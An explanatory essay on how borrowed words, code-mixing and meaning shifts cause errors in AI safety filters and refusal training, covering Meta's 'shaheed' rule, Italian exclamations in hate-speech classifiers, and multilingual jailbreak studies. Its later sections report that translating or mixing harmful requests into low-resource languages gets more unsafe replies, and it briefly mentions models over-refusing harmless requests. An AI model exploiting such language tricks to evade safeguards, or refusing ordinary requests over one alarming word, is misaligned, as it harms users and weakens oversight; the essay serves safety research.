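# Borrowed words that change meaning and the safety of multilingual AI systems

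## Borrowed words, mixed-language text and the systems that screen it

A loanword is a word that speakers of one language have taken from another and now use as their own, even if they don't know the other language. Linguists call the source language the donor and the borrowing language the recipient. Many loanwords have different meanings in the two languages. Bilingual people also often combine two languages within one sentence. Both practices matter for AI safety because companies use automatic systems to screen what people post online or write to chatbots, and what the chatbots write back. Those systems judge a text partly by its words, and a word can be vulgar in one language and ordinary in another, or sound medical in one and refer to paid sex in another. Such words may cause screening errors, and testing whether they do requires both linguistics and safety engineering.

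### Loanwords and their relatives

In *Lexical borrowing*, the linguist Haspelmath defines a loanword as any word that entered a language through borrowing at some point in its history. This definition covers more words than most speakers would guess. English *dish* looks native because it goes back to Old English and has a German relative, *Tisch* ("table"), but both words descend from a West Germanic borrowing of Latin *discus*. English borrowed the same Latin word again in the seventeenth century as *disk*. Haspelmath therefore argues that linguists can show that a word is a loan but can never show for certain that it is not.

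The main attempt to count loanwords is the Loanword Typology project, which Haspelmath and Tadmor (2009) brought together in *Loanwords in the World's Languages*. Specialists gave the words for a fixed list of 1,460 meanings in each of some 40 languages and marked which were loans. The average borrowing rate was 24.2%. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (Sousa Silva and Ahmadi, 2025) quotes this figure but warns that the rates also reflect how much is known about each language's past. Mandarin had the lowest rate, 2%, and English one of the highest, 42%, according to *Which major language has the lowest percentage of borrowing?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These rates are shares of a word list, so they do not show how often loanwords appear in ordinary messages or how many of the words changed meaning.

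Mandarin's low figure also leaves out a good deal of foreign influence, because Mandarin speakers tend to translate foreign expressions piece by piece, producing what linguists call calques. A hot dog, for example, is *re gou*, literally "hot dog". Semantic loans, in which speakers give an existing word an extra sense copied from another language, are harder to spot. German *Kopf* ("head") now also names the main word of a phrase in grammar, because English *head* does, but its spelling doesn't show that this sense was borrowed. Haspelmath describes the process as extremely common and often unnoticed.

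A pseudo-anglicism is a word that speakers of another language have built from English parts, and that English lacks or does not use in that sense. The usual example is German *Handy*, which means a mobile phone. DW's *High German, gutter English* (2013) reports that German schoolchildren are somewhat surprised to learn that English speakers say "mobile phone" or "cell" instead. Under Haspelmath's definition, a word that speakers build in their own language from borrowed parts is normally not a loanword, just as English *train station* is not one although both its roots are loans. The distinction hardly matters to someone screening text, because an English reader will misread *Handy* regardless of who coined it.

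Words can also resemble each other across languages because they share an ancestor. True cognates are related words that look alike and still share a meaning, such as English *mother* and German *Mutter*. False friends look or sound alike but differ in meaning. English *gift* and German *Gift* ("poison") are false friends that both come from an old Germanic word for giving, and neither language borrowed the word from the other. "False friend" describes a present-day mismatch and "loanword" describes a word's history, so a word can be both. A loanword whose meaning has changed becomes a false friend of its source, but many false friends did not arise through borrowing. Because *gift* and *Gift* are among these, an experiment on them supports conclusions about loanwords only by inference.

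### Loanword or switched word?

Code-mixed text combines two or more languages, often within one sentence. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) notes a technical distinction between code-switching, which happens between sentences, and code-mixing, which happens inside a clause. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi give the typical example of a Northern Kurdish chat message that opens with the English word *really* and continues in Kurdish. They treat *really* as a switch because the writer has not adapted it to Kurdish sounds or grammar. They class *deal* in a French sentence about trade as a loanword because people use it in ordinary French conversation, even though French has the word *accord*.

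Haspelmath discusses two words that are harder than those to classify as loanwords or code-switches. A speaker of Moroccan Arabic, talking about welfare payments, uses the Dutch word *uitkering* ("benefit") with an Arabic article in front of it. A speaker of Australian German says that "we" must *reporten* someone to the police, adding a German verb ending to English *report*. In theory, *reporten* is a loanword if it is stored in the speaker's mental vocabulary as part of their German, and a code-switch otherwise. Linguists can't observe this directly, so they rely on outward signs.

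In Haspelmath's view, the most reliable sign that a word is a loan is that people who speak only the recipient language use it. That test fails where the whole community is bilingual. Linguists can then look at frequency, and treat a word as a loan if speakers regularly use it when the concept comes up. They can also look for adaptation, meaning changes in sound, spelling or endings that fit the word to the recipient language. But speakers also put native endings on foreign words they use only once, and a strong accent can make a switch between languages sound like an established loan. Matras (2021), in *Borrowing*, finds loans and switches hardest to tell apart when active bilinguals alternate between expressions that mean the same thing. Every loanword also began as somebody's innovation and spread gradually, so at any moment some words are only partly established.

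The distinction between code-switching and borrowing matters for AI safety because a person who switches into English for a word usually intends its English sense, while a settled loanword has had time to acquire a sense of its own. A safety system's failure on code-mixed text may therefore have nothing to do with changed meanings. Researchers can't easily use a language model to separate the two cases, since current models are poor at identifying loanwords.

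Code-mixed text is often romanized, meaning written in Latin letters. People who mix Hindi with English online, for example, commonly write the Hindi this way. Romanized text seldom has a single agreed spelling, and Gupta and colleagues point out that this variation makes it harder for a model to break words into the pieces it works with. A single Hindi-English message can therefore combine mixed languages, irregular spelling and a borrowed word whose meaning has changed, and any of these might set off a filter.

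### How meanings shift

A meaning shift is the difference between what a borrowed word means in the donor language and what it means in the recipient. The meaning often narrows. Merriam-Webster defines the English noun *shitstorm* as a wildly chaotic and unmanageable situation or controversy, and labels it vulgar slang. The German dictionary Duden added *Shitstorm* in 2013, when, according to DW, the major English dictionaries still had no entry for it. Duden defined the word more narrowly, as a storm of outrage on social media.

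Meanings can widen too. Russian *piar*, from the English abbreviation "PR", now covers nearly every sort of promotion and hype. *Shitstorm* may be widening again. In the comments on *Taking shit from the chancellor*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one person insisted that the German word applies only to outrage online, and another replied that everybody he knew used it for any kind of uproar. Two comments can't establish how Germans use the word, but the disagreement is a reminder that a borrowed word can keep changing after a dictionary has defined it.

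Sometimes a new meaning replaces the old one. In Japanese, *kanningu*, from English "cunning", means cheating, and *tarento*, from "talent", means an entertainer or celebrity. Nippon.com's *Learning and Loving the Japanese Language* gives both examples, along with *mōningu sābisu* ("morning service"), which an English speaker might well take to mean a church service but which is a set breakfast with toast and a hot drink. The shifts are regular enough that Takamura, Nagata and Kawasaki (2017), in *Analyzing Semantic Changes in Japanese Loanwords*, could study them by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

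A word can become more or less offensive when it is borrowed, whether or not its meaning changes, and this kind of shift matters most for a safety system. In December 2018 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told a technology conference that an old remark of hers about the internet had brought on quite a *Shitstorm*. Merkel, known as a staid speaker, meant the word as a mild joke at her own expense. Anatol Stefanowitsch, a professor of English linguistics in Berlin whose comments Language Log reproduces, explained that taking such a word out of its original setting shifts and softens it, because its English associations do not carry over. Another possible explanation is that Germans mind swearing less, and DW does call the native equivalent, *Scheisse*, comparatively mild. But Stefanowitsch was sure that Merkel would not have used a direct German translation. If he is right, the loanword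 is milder than that translation as well as its English parts, and tolerance of swearing cannot fully explain why she used it.

In Japan, "delivery health" is an escort business that sends sex workers to customers' homes and hotel rooms, though the name sounds harmless to an English speaker, suggesting a courier bringing medicine or perhaps a visiting nurse. The journalist Ikoma, in *Naming Desire*, describes the short form *deriheru* as Japanese-made English and repeats the story that an adult magazine, *MAN-ZOKU*, coined the name. A revision of Japan's adult-entertainment law, in force from April 1999, created a category for such businesses. They may operate if they notify the authorities and do not sell intercourse, which a separate law prohibits.

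A system that leans on English would probably make opposite errors on these two words. It would tend to flag a harmless German post about a *Shitstorm* and to pass a Japanese advertisement for "delivery health" where the rules forbid sexual services. This prediction rests only on the words' meanings, and dictionary evidence cannot confirm how systems behave. Identifying the right sense is also not enough to tell whether a text is harmful. A news report on how Japan licenses *deriheru* firms is harmless, but a message pressing a teenager to work for one is not, although the word means the same in both.

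### How safety systems screen text

The oldest method is the word list. An operator lists forbidden words, and a program checks each incoming text for them, usually after converting everything to lower case and undoing simple disguises such as a digit in place of a letter. The program ignores context. An entry for "shit" misses *Shitstorm* if the program matches only whole words. Matching the letters anywhere catches it, but also catches every innocent word that contains them. Engineers call these false matches the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name includes an obscenity. "Delivery health" is hard to catch for different reasons. An operator cannot sensibly ban "delivery" or "health", and an entry for the full phrase in Latin letters does not match the same phrase in Japanese script.

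A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt, post or response as safe or unsafe. Its developers train it on texts labelled by people or other models. In use, it splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into an embedding, adjusts the embeddings based on the surrounding tokens, and produces a score for the whole text, for instance between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the system flags a text *x* if its score *s(x)* is at least *t*. Because the surrounding words affect the score, a classifier can in principle distinguish the German *Shitstorm* from the English one, but whether it does depends on its training.

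Raising the threshold lets more harmless posts through, but also more harmful ones. Suppose a harmless German post about a politician's *Shitstorm* scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, so the system flags it. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, the post goes through, and so does every harmful text that scores from 0.5 up to 0.7. Using one threshold for many languages makes the problem worse. If an operator tunes it on English, and harmful texts in Swahili generally score lower than equivalent English ones, the system will let more of the Swahili texts through, even if no word has changed its meaning.

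Refusal training teaches the chatbot itself to decline harmful requests. Developers write refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, then adjust the model to make those replies more likely. Usually, people or another model then compare alternative replies, and further training favours the better ones. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them a model can learn to refuse a request because of a single alarming word, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. The operator has no threshold to adjust after refusal training. The model produces only a reply, which may be a refusal, a full answer or something in between.

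Many services combine these methods, with one classifier checking the request before the chatbot receives it and another checking the reply. A test of the whole service can then show that harmful text got through, but not which layer failed.

### Counting the errors

Every one of these systems can go wrong in two ways. A miss is harmful text that the system lets through, including a harmful request that a chatbot answers. A false alarm is harmless text that the system flags or refuses. Each error has its own rate:

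miss rate = harmful texts let through ÷ all harmful texts

false-alarm rate = harmless texts flagged or refused ÷ all harmless texts

The miss rate is a share of harmful texts, while the false-alarm rate is a share of harmless ones, which are far more numerous on a real service. If a hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter with a 10% miss rate catches 900 harmful messages and lets 100 through. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless messages, so more than two thirds of the flagged messages are harmless. If borrowed words raised the false-alarm rate for German by a percentage point or two, many German speakers would notice, but a test made up only of harmful prompts would not detect the increase.

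Much of the research on chatbots uses such a test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful response. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and 24 of the replies are harmful, the rate is 12%. The rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows for each request and on who judges the replies, since a judge with weak Zulu may misread a Zulu reply. It also differs from the share of requests that the model fails to refuse, because a model may answer a dangerous question in a language it handles badly and produce nothing useful. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have the best possible rate, zero.

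To show that a borrowed word's changed meaning caused a high attack success rate in one language, testers would need pairs of requests that match in language, spelling and intent and differ only in whether they contain that word. Without that control, almost anything else in a sentence could have caused the failure.

### The question and four possible answers

Safety classifiers and refusal training may fail because words changed meaning when they were borrowed, or the failures may have other causes. Published studies suggest four explanations, and several can hold at once, for different systems or even for the same message.

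There are four views on whether and why borrowed words cause errors in AI safety systems. The first is that changed meanings do cause errors, because a system applies the donor language's sense to a word that no longer has it. The second is that safety training is too thin outside English, so a system performs worse on all text in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models), whether or not it contains borrowed words. The third is that unfamiliar spelling and script cause the errors, because they break words into pieces that were rare in the system's training data. The fourth is that refusal mostly carries over from one language to another, because models represent harmful requests in much the same way across languages, so the choice of a single word would have little effect.

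## The view that changed word meanings cause the errors

A safety system learns how risky a word is from its training texts, which are mostly English. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) reports that hate-speech datasets in particular are mostly English. If speakers of another language use the same word differently and the system still applies the English risk estimate, it will flag harmless text where the local meaning is milder and miss harmful text where it is worse. This can happen without any malfunction, because the estimate was correct for the texts it came from.

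### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights to a baseline of −3, and converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + the sum of the word weights

A text with no alarming words has a *z* of −3 and scores 0.05. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags a text once *z* reaches 0, so a single word with a weight of at least 3 can trigger a flag.

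For example, a borrowed word might be a strong obscenity in the donor language but only slightly rude in the recipient language. Training on the donor language gives the word a weight of +4. With that weight, a harmless sentence in the recipient language that contains the word has a *z* of 1 and scores 0.73, so the classifier wrongly flags it. A weight of +0.5 would suit the recipient language better, and the sentence would score 0.08 and pass.

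The reverse case produces a miss. Suppose a word is harmless in the donor language and has a weight of 0, but in the recipient language it names something the operator forbids and should have a weight of +4. An advertisement containing the word scores 0.05 and passes, although it should score 0.73. An advertisement for "delivery health", the Japanese name for an escort service, could pass in this way.

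In this model, a shift in meaning changes the outcome only if it moves a text's score across the threshold. If a small shift leaves a word with a weight of +2 when it should have +1, the sentence scores 0.27 instead of 0.12, and both scores are well under the threshold. This is one reason to expect that most loanwords, even those with changed meanings, cause no safety errors.

The wrong weight can reach the new language through spelling or translation. German *Shitstorm* has the same letters as the English word, so a model is likely to process the two alike. A multilingual model also tends to represent words of similar meaning by similar embeddings, so what it learns about an English insult affects how it treats the insult's dictionary equivalent in Spanish. People who write rules for several languages can make the same mistake by relying on a dictionary. The best-documented cases came about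 mainly through translation, so they are limited evidence about borrowed words.

### "Shaheed" and the English word "martyr"

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of terrorists, criminals and other people it has designated as dangerous. In February 2023 it asked its Oversight Board whether to keep removing every post that used the Arabic word *shaheed* for anyone on the list. Meta funds the Board through a trust and is bound by its rulings on individual posts, but not by its wider recommendations.

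Meta (2023) explained the rule in its request. *Shaheed* is usually translated into English as "martyr", which means someone who suffered or died for a justified cause and is normally a compliment. Meta therefore presumed that anyone who called a listed person *shaheed* was praising them, which its rules prohibited. In effect, it judged an Arabic word by the connotations of an English one. Yet in the same request, Meta described *shaheed* as a loanword in many languages, conceded that English has no direct equivalent, and said that usage varies from one language to another.

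Meta's public rules also translated "martyr" as *shaheed*. An example of forbidden praise in the rules called Timothy McVeigh, a convicted American terrorist, a martyr, and the Arabic version called him a *shaheed*.

The Oversight Board's opinion, *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, followed in March 2024 and describes a much wider range of uses. People use *shaheed* for someone who died in a war, in a natural disaster or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and, in parts of West Asia and North Africa, a surname. New Zealand's government told the Board that it had used the plural, *shuhada*, to honour the victims of the terrorist shooting in Christchurch.

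Meta allowed *shaheed* for people who were not on its list, but its rule for listed people was very blunt. Meta normally lets users report on, condemn or neutrally discuss listed people, but it did not extend those exceptions to posts containing *shaheed*. The Board said the rule would remove a complaint about the state of a local road whose name includes a listed person's name and the honorific, as well as a government press release confirming a listed person's death. It also described a post that the rule permitted but that Meta might well remove by mistake, in which a relative calls a victim of terrorism *shaheed* and condemns the attackers by name. Each removal counted as a severe strike, and users could lose their accounts after several strikes.

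Meta estimated that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. According to a footnote in the request, the company had not run a statistical analysis to establish this and was relying on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) repeats the estimate as fact, without this qualification. Meta had firmer evidence for a narrower finding. In content it reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, the word was the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Both findings cover all removals, including any that were correct, and neither Meta nor the Board published the share that was wrong.

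After the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, the Board commissioned a study of how people were using the word *shaheed*. Of more than 12,000 public posts containing it, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed organisation or person. This is good evidence that people do not usually use *shaheed* to praise terrorists. It is weaker evidence about the rule, because researchers could see only the posts that remained online. Meta had already removed many of the disputed posts, which applied the word to listed people.

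The Board concluded that Meta should stop treating the word as a violation in itself. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that called a listed person *shaheed* if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Even then, news reports, condemnation and neutral discussion would remain exempt. In the toy classifier, this is like reducing the word's weight from +4 to about +0.5, so that the score depends mainly on other evidence. If a picture of a rifle has a weight of +3, a post with the word alone scores 0.08, and a post with both scores 0.62.

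Some Board members disagreed, pointing out that terrorist organisations use *shaheed* to glorify people who commit violence, which can help the organisations recruit. Others in the minority noted that nobody had good data on either the harm the word does or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. CyberWell, which had sent the Board its own analysis, describes the opinion in its commentary *Shaheed* as loosening the rules on glorifying violence. The dispute was partly about values, but also about how often each sense of the word occurs in posts about listed people, a factual question that nobody had answered.

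According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), the company at first promised only to study whether the main recommendation was feasible. Its staff then tested the proposed guidance on real posts from the countries where the word is common. In July 2024 Meta committed to the change, after initial results indicated that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content. It told the Board in October 2024 that it had revised its reviewers' instructions. In August 2025, Meta announced in *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) that users could apply the word to listed people if their posts contained no signals of violence and no praise of dangerous individuals or organisations. Meta's public policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, still did not mention the word in October 2026. It also allows Meta to remove "unclear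 or contextless references" to the most dangerous people and groups, so a post that merely mentions a listed person with the honorific could still be removed.

The Oversight Board tried to measure the effect. Its data team collected 31,498 posts that contained *shaheed* and had more than 50,000 views each, and found 19.5% more such posts per day between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The increase is consistent with the old rule having suppressed ordinary speech. But the team had no comparison group, and the use of a word for the dead rises and falls with the news. The count also includes posts in which the word did not refer to a listed person.

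The case is strong evidence that a system can make errors on a large scale by treating a word as if it had only one sense. It is less clear whether borrowing contributed to those errors. Meta thought it was over-enforcing "particularly among Arabic speakers", and for them *shaheed* is not a loanword. The main mismatch was between an Arabic word and its English translation. The best example of a borrowed use comes from Pakistan, where, as Meta acknowledged, journalists call listed people *shaheed* without sharing their ideology. But nobody compared the Pakistani sense with the Arabic one, so the example cannot show that the word changed meaning when speakers borrowed it.

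### Insults that work as exclamations

Meta's rule was a human decision, but an experiment can help show whether a trained model makes the same sort of mistake by itself. In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) trained classifiers on hate speech in one or two languages and tested them on another language not used in that training, a method called zero-shot transfer. The languages were English, Italian and Spanish, and the hate speech targeted either immigrants or women. The main model was multilingual BERT, which its developers had first trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

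Nozza measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a model handles hateful and harmless texts, so a model that labels everything the same way scores poorly. On misogyny in Italian, a model trained on Italian scored 0.808, one trained on English 0.449, and one trained on Spanish 0.337. Spanish showed a similar drop, from 0.839 with Spanish training to 0.546 with English. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022), which takes Nozza's results as its baseline, counts transfer as a failure when the score falls by more than 25%. Four of the six transfers between languages failed by that definition. Scores hardly changed in the other two, which were both transfers into English.

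Nozza then read the tweets that the models had got wrong. Many contained *porca puttana* or *porca troia*, Italian phrases that combine the word for a pig with a word for a slut. Italians use them as exclamations, much as English speakers say "bloody hell". In one of the misclassified tweets, the writer asked how on earth anyone could break a washing machine. Spanish *puta* ("bitch") is a real insult to women, but people also use it to express surprise. English has no close counterpart to these uses, so a model that had learned about misogyny from English had no examples of them.

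The classifiers' results on tweets containing such expressions were very different depending on the training language:

| Test language | Tweets with the expressions | Correct, trained on other languages | Correct, trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 | 9 (3%) | 291 (99%) |
| Spanish | 627 | 365 (58%) | 514 (82%) |

The Italian result is unusually clear. The test set had 276 tweets containing *porca puttana*. Human annotators had marked all of them as not misogynous, but the zero-shot model consistently labelled them misogynous. Nozza also used an algorithm that estimates how much each phrase contributes to a prediction. In the washing-machine tweet, it attributed the error to *porca puttana*. In the model trained on Italian, the same phrase pushed the prediction towards "not misogynous".

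The results on hate speech against immigrants count against the explanation that the models were just worse in a language they had not trained on. A model trained on English scored 0.633 on Spanish, and a model trained on Spanish scored 0.630. The misogyny test used the same model and pair of languages, but here nothing was lost in transfer. The comparison is imperfect because the Spanish model had only 1,618 tweets about immigrants to learn from and was mediocre to begin with. Still, a general weakness in Spanish should have affected both topics.

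When Nozza removed the taboo expressions from the data, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662, and from Spanish to Italian from 0.337 to 0.627. That closed about three fifths of the gap to the model trained on Italian. The English training data would hardly have contained the Italian phrases, so the gain from English probably came from removing them from the test data. Transfer from Italian to Spanish barely improved, from 0.463 to 0.479. The expressions therefore account for much of the failure in Italian, but most of the failure in Spanish must have another cause, at least for the model trained on Italian. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* rightly calls the expressions only one possible cause.

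These words are native to Italian and Spanish, and English has no word spelled *puttana* that could have misled the English-trained model. As far as anyone can tell from the outside, the model linked the Italian insult to English insults with the same literal meaning and assigned it their level of risk. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can judge a word by a sense the word does not have in context. Applying that claim to loanwords is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A loanword shares its spelling as well as a meaning with the English word, so the wrong sense could influence the model more strongly.

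### Word lists and borrowed swearing

A word list is the toy classifier with an unlimited weight on every entry, so its false alarms depend entirely on how often people use the listed words harmlessly. By a rough calculation from Nozza's data, a misogyny filter that listed *porca puttana* would have flagged 276 of the Italian tweets, all of them wrongly. One that listed *hijo de puta* ("son of a bitch") would have flagged 64 Spanish tweets, 57 of them (89%) wrongly. These datasets came from keyword searches, so the percentages will not match ordinary traffic. They also depend on the filter's purpose, since an operator who wanted to keep all swearing off a children's site would regard all these flags as correct.

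An operator who builds lists for many languages by translating an English one will reproduce this problem, because translation preserves a word's literal meaning without accounting for how people use it. Outsiders can seldom check how bad the results are. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, complains that Meta has refused for years to disclose the terms it bans outright. The Oversight Board reports that Meta audited its lists of slurs for 22 countries that held elections in 2024, to enforce its rules more accurately, but the Board gives no error rates. It also asked Meta to publish the accuracy of the classifiers that enforce its policy on dangerous organisations, in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta answered that it measures this accuracy but does not intend to share the data.

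Borrowed swear words should be a particular problem for translated or shared lists, because they can lose force when another language borrows them. One example is Angela Merkel's use of *Shitstorm* in German.

Italian exclamations show, however, that a swear word can lose its literal force without being borrowed. The experts Meta consulted said something similar about *shaheed*, which had become "desensitized and disconnected from praise" in some contexts. Frequent use may weaken native and borrowed words in much the same way. If so, borrowed swear words would belong to a larger class of words that sound worse than they are, and a safety team that looked only at loanwords would miss most of that class. One chancellor's joke is not enough to establish how large the effect of borrowing is. Measuring it would require native speakers to rate the same word in both languages, alongside native swear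 words of similar frequency.

### Can context solve the problem?

The main objection to this argument is that it describes old technology: word lists, blanket rules and classifiers from 2021. Modern models can use the rest of a message to work out which sense a word has.

The objection is partly right, but the classifiers in Nozza's experiment also use context. When Nozza trained multilingual BERT on Italian, it classified 99% of the difficult tweets correctly. The model could therefore distinguish an exclamation from an insult, but it lacked the examples to do so when trained only on other languages. Adding just 25 Italian tweets, a random 1% of the Italian training data, to the Spanish and English training data raised the model's score from 0.440 to 0.660.

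Using a larger model, XLM-R, helped only somewhat. Nozza repeated the misogyny tests with this model, which was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text. The score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.604, but the score for transfer from Italian to Spanish fell from 0.463 to 0.404. Both were far below the scores above 0.8 that XLM-R reached when it was trained in the test language.

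The training data of a current guard model probably includes many uses of *porca puttana* as an exclamation, so the model may no longer make the mistakes that models made in 2021. This objection is weaker for rarer words, new slang and languages with less online text than Italian. Benchmarks of false friends can test whether today's models identify the right sense of a word, but a model might do so and still give the text the wrong safety label.

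A safety classifier can learn errors from the rules its human labelers follow. Meta says it trains its classifiers on its human reviewers' decisions. Before October 2024, those reviewers were told to treat every use of *shaheed* for a listed person as a violation. A classifier trained on their decisions would have learned that blanket rule even if it was able to use context, and a better classifier would have learned it more faithfully. Meta has not published enough about its Arabic classifier for anyone to confirm this, but it follows from how such training works.

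Some posts also give little context. Meta said that even a human reviewer often cannot tell from a post what its author meant by *shaheed*. One of the Oversight Board's examples is a photograph of a protest with the word on a placard, which gives a model no more context than it gives a person. In such cases the system must rely on the word's usual sense, so it matters a great deal which language that sense comes from.

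If those 25 Italian tweets could correct so many errors, then a shortage of local training data was a cause alongside the changed meanings. The difference in meaning determined which tweets the model got wrong, and the lack of Italian data left those errors uncorrected. *Data-Efficient Strategies* concludes that developers should collect some labelled data in the target language. That advice holds on either explanation, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

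### Errors that follow the word

Unlike the rival explanations, the view that changed meanings cause the errors predicts that errors will depend on which words are used, even when a tester keeps the mix of languages, the spelling conventions and the script the same.

A tester could take a harmless German sentence about a politician's *Shitstorm* and replace that word with *Empörungswelle* ("wave of outrage"). Both versions are ordinary German in ordinary spelling. In the toy model, the two words have weights of +4 and +0.5, which give the sentences *z* values of 1 and −2.5, a difference of 3.5. If the classifier also scores all German text too high, with a baseline of −2 instead of −3, the scores rise from 0.73 and 0.08 to 0.88 and 0.18, but the *z* values still differ by 3.5. A weakness that affects all German text equally does not change this difference, which comes only from the choice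 of word.

The design needs two further controls. *Shitstorm* is visibly English, and a classifier might react to any English word in a German sentence. To check this, the tester should replace *Besprechung* with *Meeting*, a loanword that kept its English meaning. If *Meeting* also raises the score, the cause is foreignness, not a change of meaning. The tester should also run harmless English sentences containing "shitstorm". If the filter flags those too, it is flagging swearing in general, and a change of meaning isn't needed to explain why it flags the German word.

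Neither of the main cases meets this standard. Nozza's case comes closer, because the languages, script and model stayed the same while results differed sharply between tweets with and without certain phrases. But nobody swapped the phrases for milder ones in otherwise identical tweets, and people who write *porca puttana* may differ from other users in what else they write. False alarms on code-mixed posts are even harder to interpret, because such posts differ from monolingual ones in several ways at once.

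If changed meanings cause the errors, the kind of error should also be predictable. Within a single language, words that became milder when speakers borrowed them should cause false alarms, and words that acquired a more dangerous sense should cause misses. Thin training data or unfamiliar spelling might raise both kinds of error, but neither would explain why the kind of error depended on how a word's meaning had changed. So far, the evidence covers only false alarms, which both *shaheed* and the Italian exclamations produced. Misses are still only inferred from the meanings of words such as "delivery health".

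## The view that safety training is too thin outside English

A chatbot learns to read languages during pretraining, from enormous amounts of web text in many languages. It learns to refuse harmful requests later, from far less text, most of it in English. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in Swahili, or in a mixture of Swahili and English, without having learned to decline it. If this gap is the cause, systems would fail to refuse such requests even if borrowed words had kept their original meanings.

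### Missing weights

The toy classifier described earlier adds the weights of a text's words to a baseline of −3 and flags the text when the total, *z*, reaches 0. Suppose an English sentence contains three alarming words, each with a weight of +1.5. Its *z* is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82, so the classifier flags it. If a bilingual writer puts two of those words in Hindi, and the classifier's safety training included no Hindi, both words have a weight of 0 even though their meaning is the same. *z* falls to −1.5, and the sentence passes with a score of 0.18. A loanword with a changed meaning causes a different problem, because the classifier has a weight for it but that weight is wrong.

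In their survey, Gupta and colleagues use the term "lexical dilution" for a similar effect, in which mixing languages leaves fewer of the words that keyword defences rely on. They credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Aswal and Jaiswal on Hindi-English prompts and do not measure the effect themselves. Dilution easily explains how mixed text gets past a word list, but less obviously why it works on chatbots, which process whole sentences and can often translate the words in question.

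A word with no weight in the classifier cannot trigger a flag, so missing weights should mainly cause misses, whereas changed meanings should cause both misses and false alarms. If thin safety training is the cause, failures should also be more common in languages and language mixtures that the training covers less, whichever words the writer chooses.

### The same requests in rarer languages

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test called MultiJail, which *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses. It has 315 harmful English requests, most of them from a public dataset of attacks on models made by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, which the researchers grouped by their share of a large web archive: over 1% for high-resource languages, 0.1% to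 1% for medium-resource ones, and less than 0.1% for low-resource ones. They then tested two OpenAI models of the time and counted unsafe replies:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The requests were the same in every language, so shifts in the meanings of a few words are unlikely to explain such a broad trend. But each group contains only three languages, so a single language can change how the groups rank. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of the requests in Bengali. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have averaged about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource figure. For GPT-4, the low-resource languages remain the worst group even without Bengali.

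*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found a sharper divide in GPT-4 with a different set of requests. Between 0% and 2% of GPT-4's relevant replies were harmful in nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. Irrelevant replies were common in the low-resource languages, so the harmful share of all replies was lower. In Hausa, for instance, 32% of relevant replies were harmful, but only about 24% of all replies. GPT-4 was therefore both less safe and less competent in these languages, and a test that counts only harmful replies cannot separate the two weaknesses.

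### Requests that mix languages

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, used MultiJail to study code-mixed text. For each of the 315 requests, they had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions into one, which contained almost eight languages on average. In mid-2024 they tested ten models, all of them now old, on the mixed requests and on single-language versions. GPT-4o also judged the replies. Besides the attack success rate, Yoo and colleagues measured comprehension, the share of replies that showed the model had understood the request. Their main table covers six of the models:

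| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Javanese | Attack success, mixed | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 29.52% | 94.16% | 65.40% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 26.03% | 89.05% | 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 3.18% | 95.43% | 80.25% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.28% | 28.59% | 33.63% | 97.18% | 78.11% |
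| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.45% | 41.11% | 46.74% | 90.16% | 85.14% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.13% | 37.17% | 43.17% | 91.08% | 70.18% |

The paper's headline claim is that mixing made attacks 46.7% more successful than requests in English. That figure does not follow from the results for these six models, whose average success rate more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.4%.

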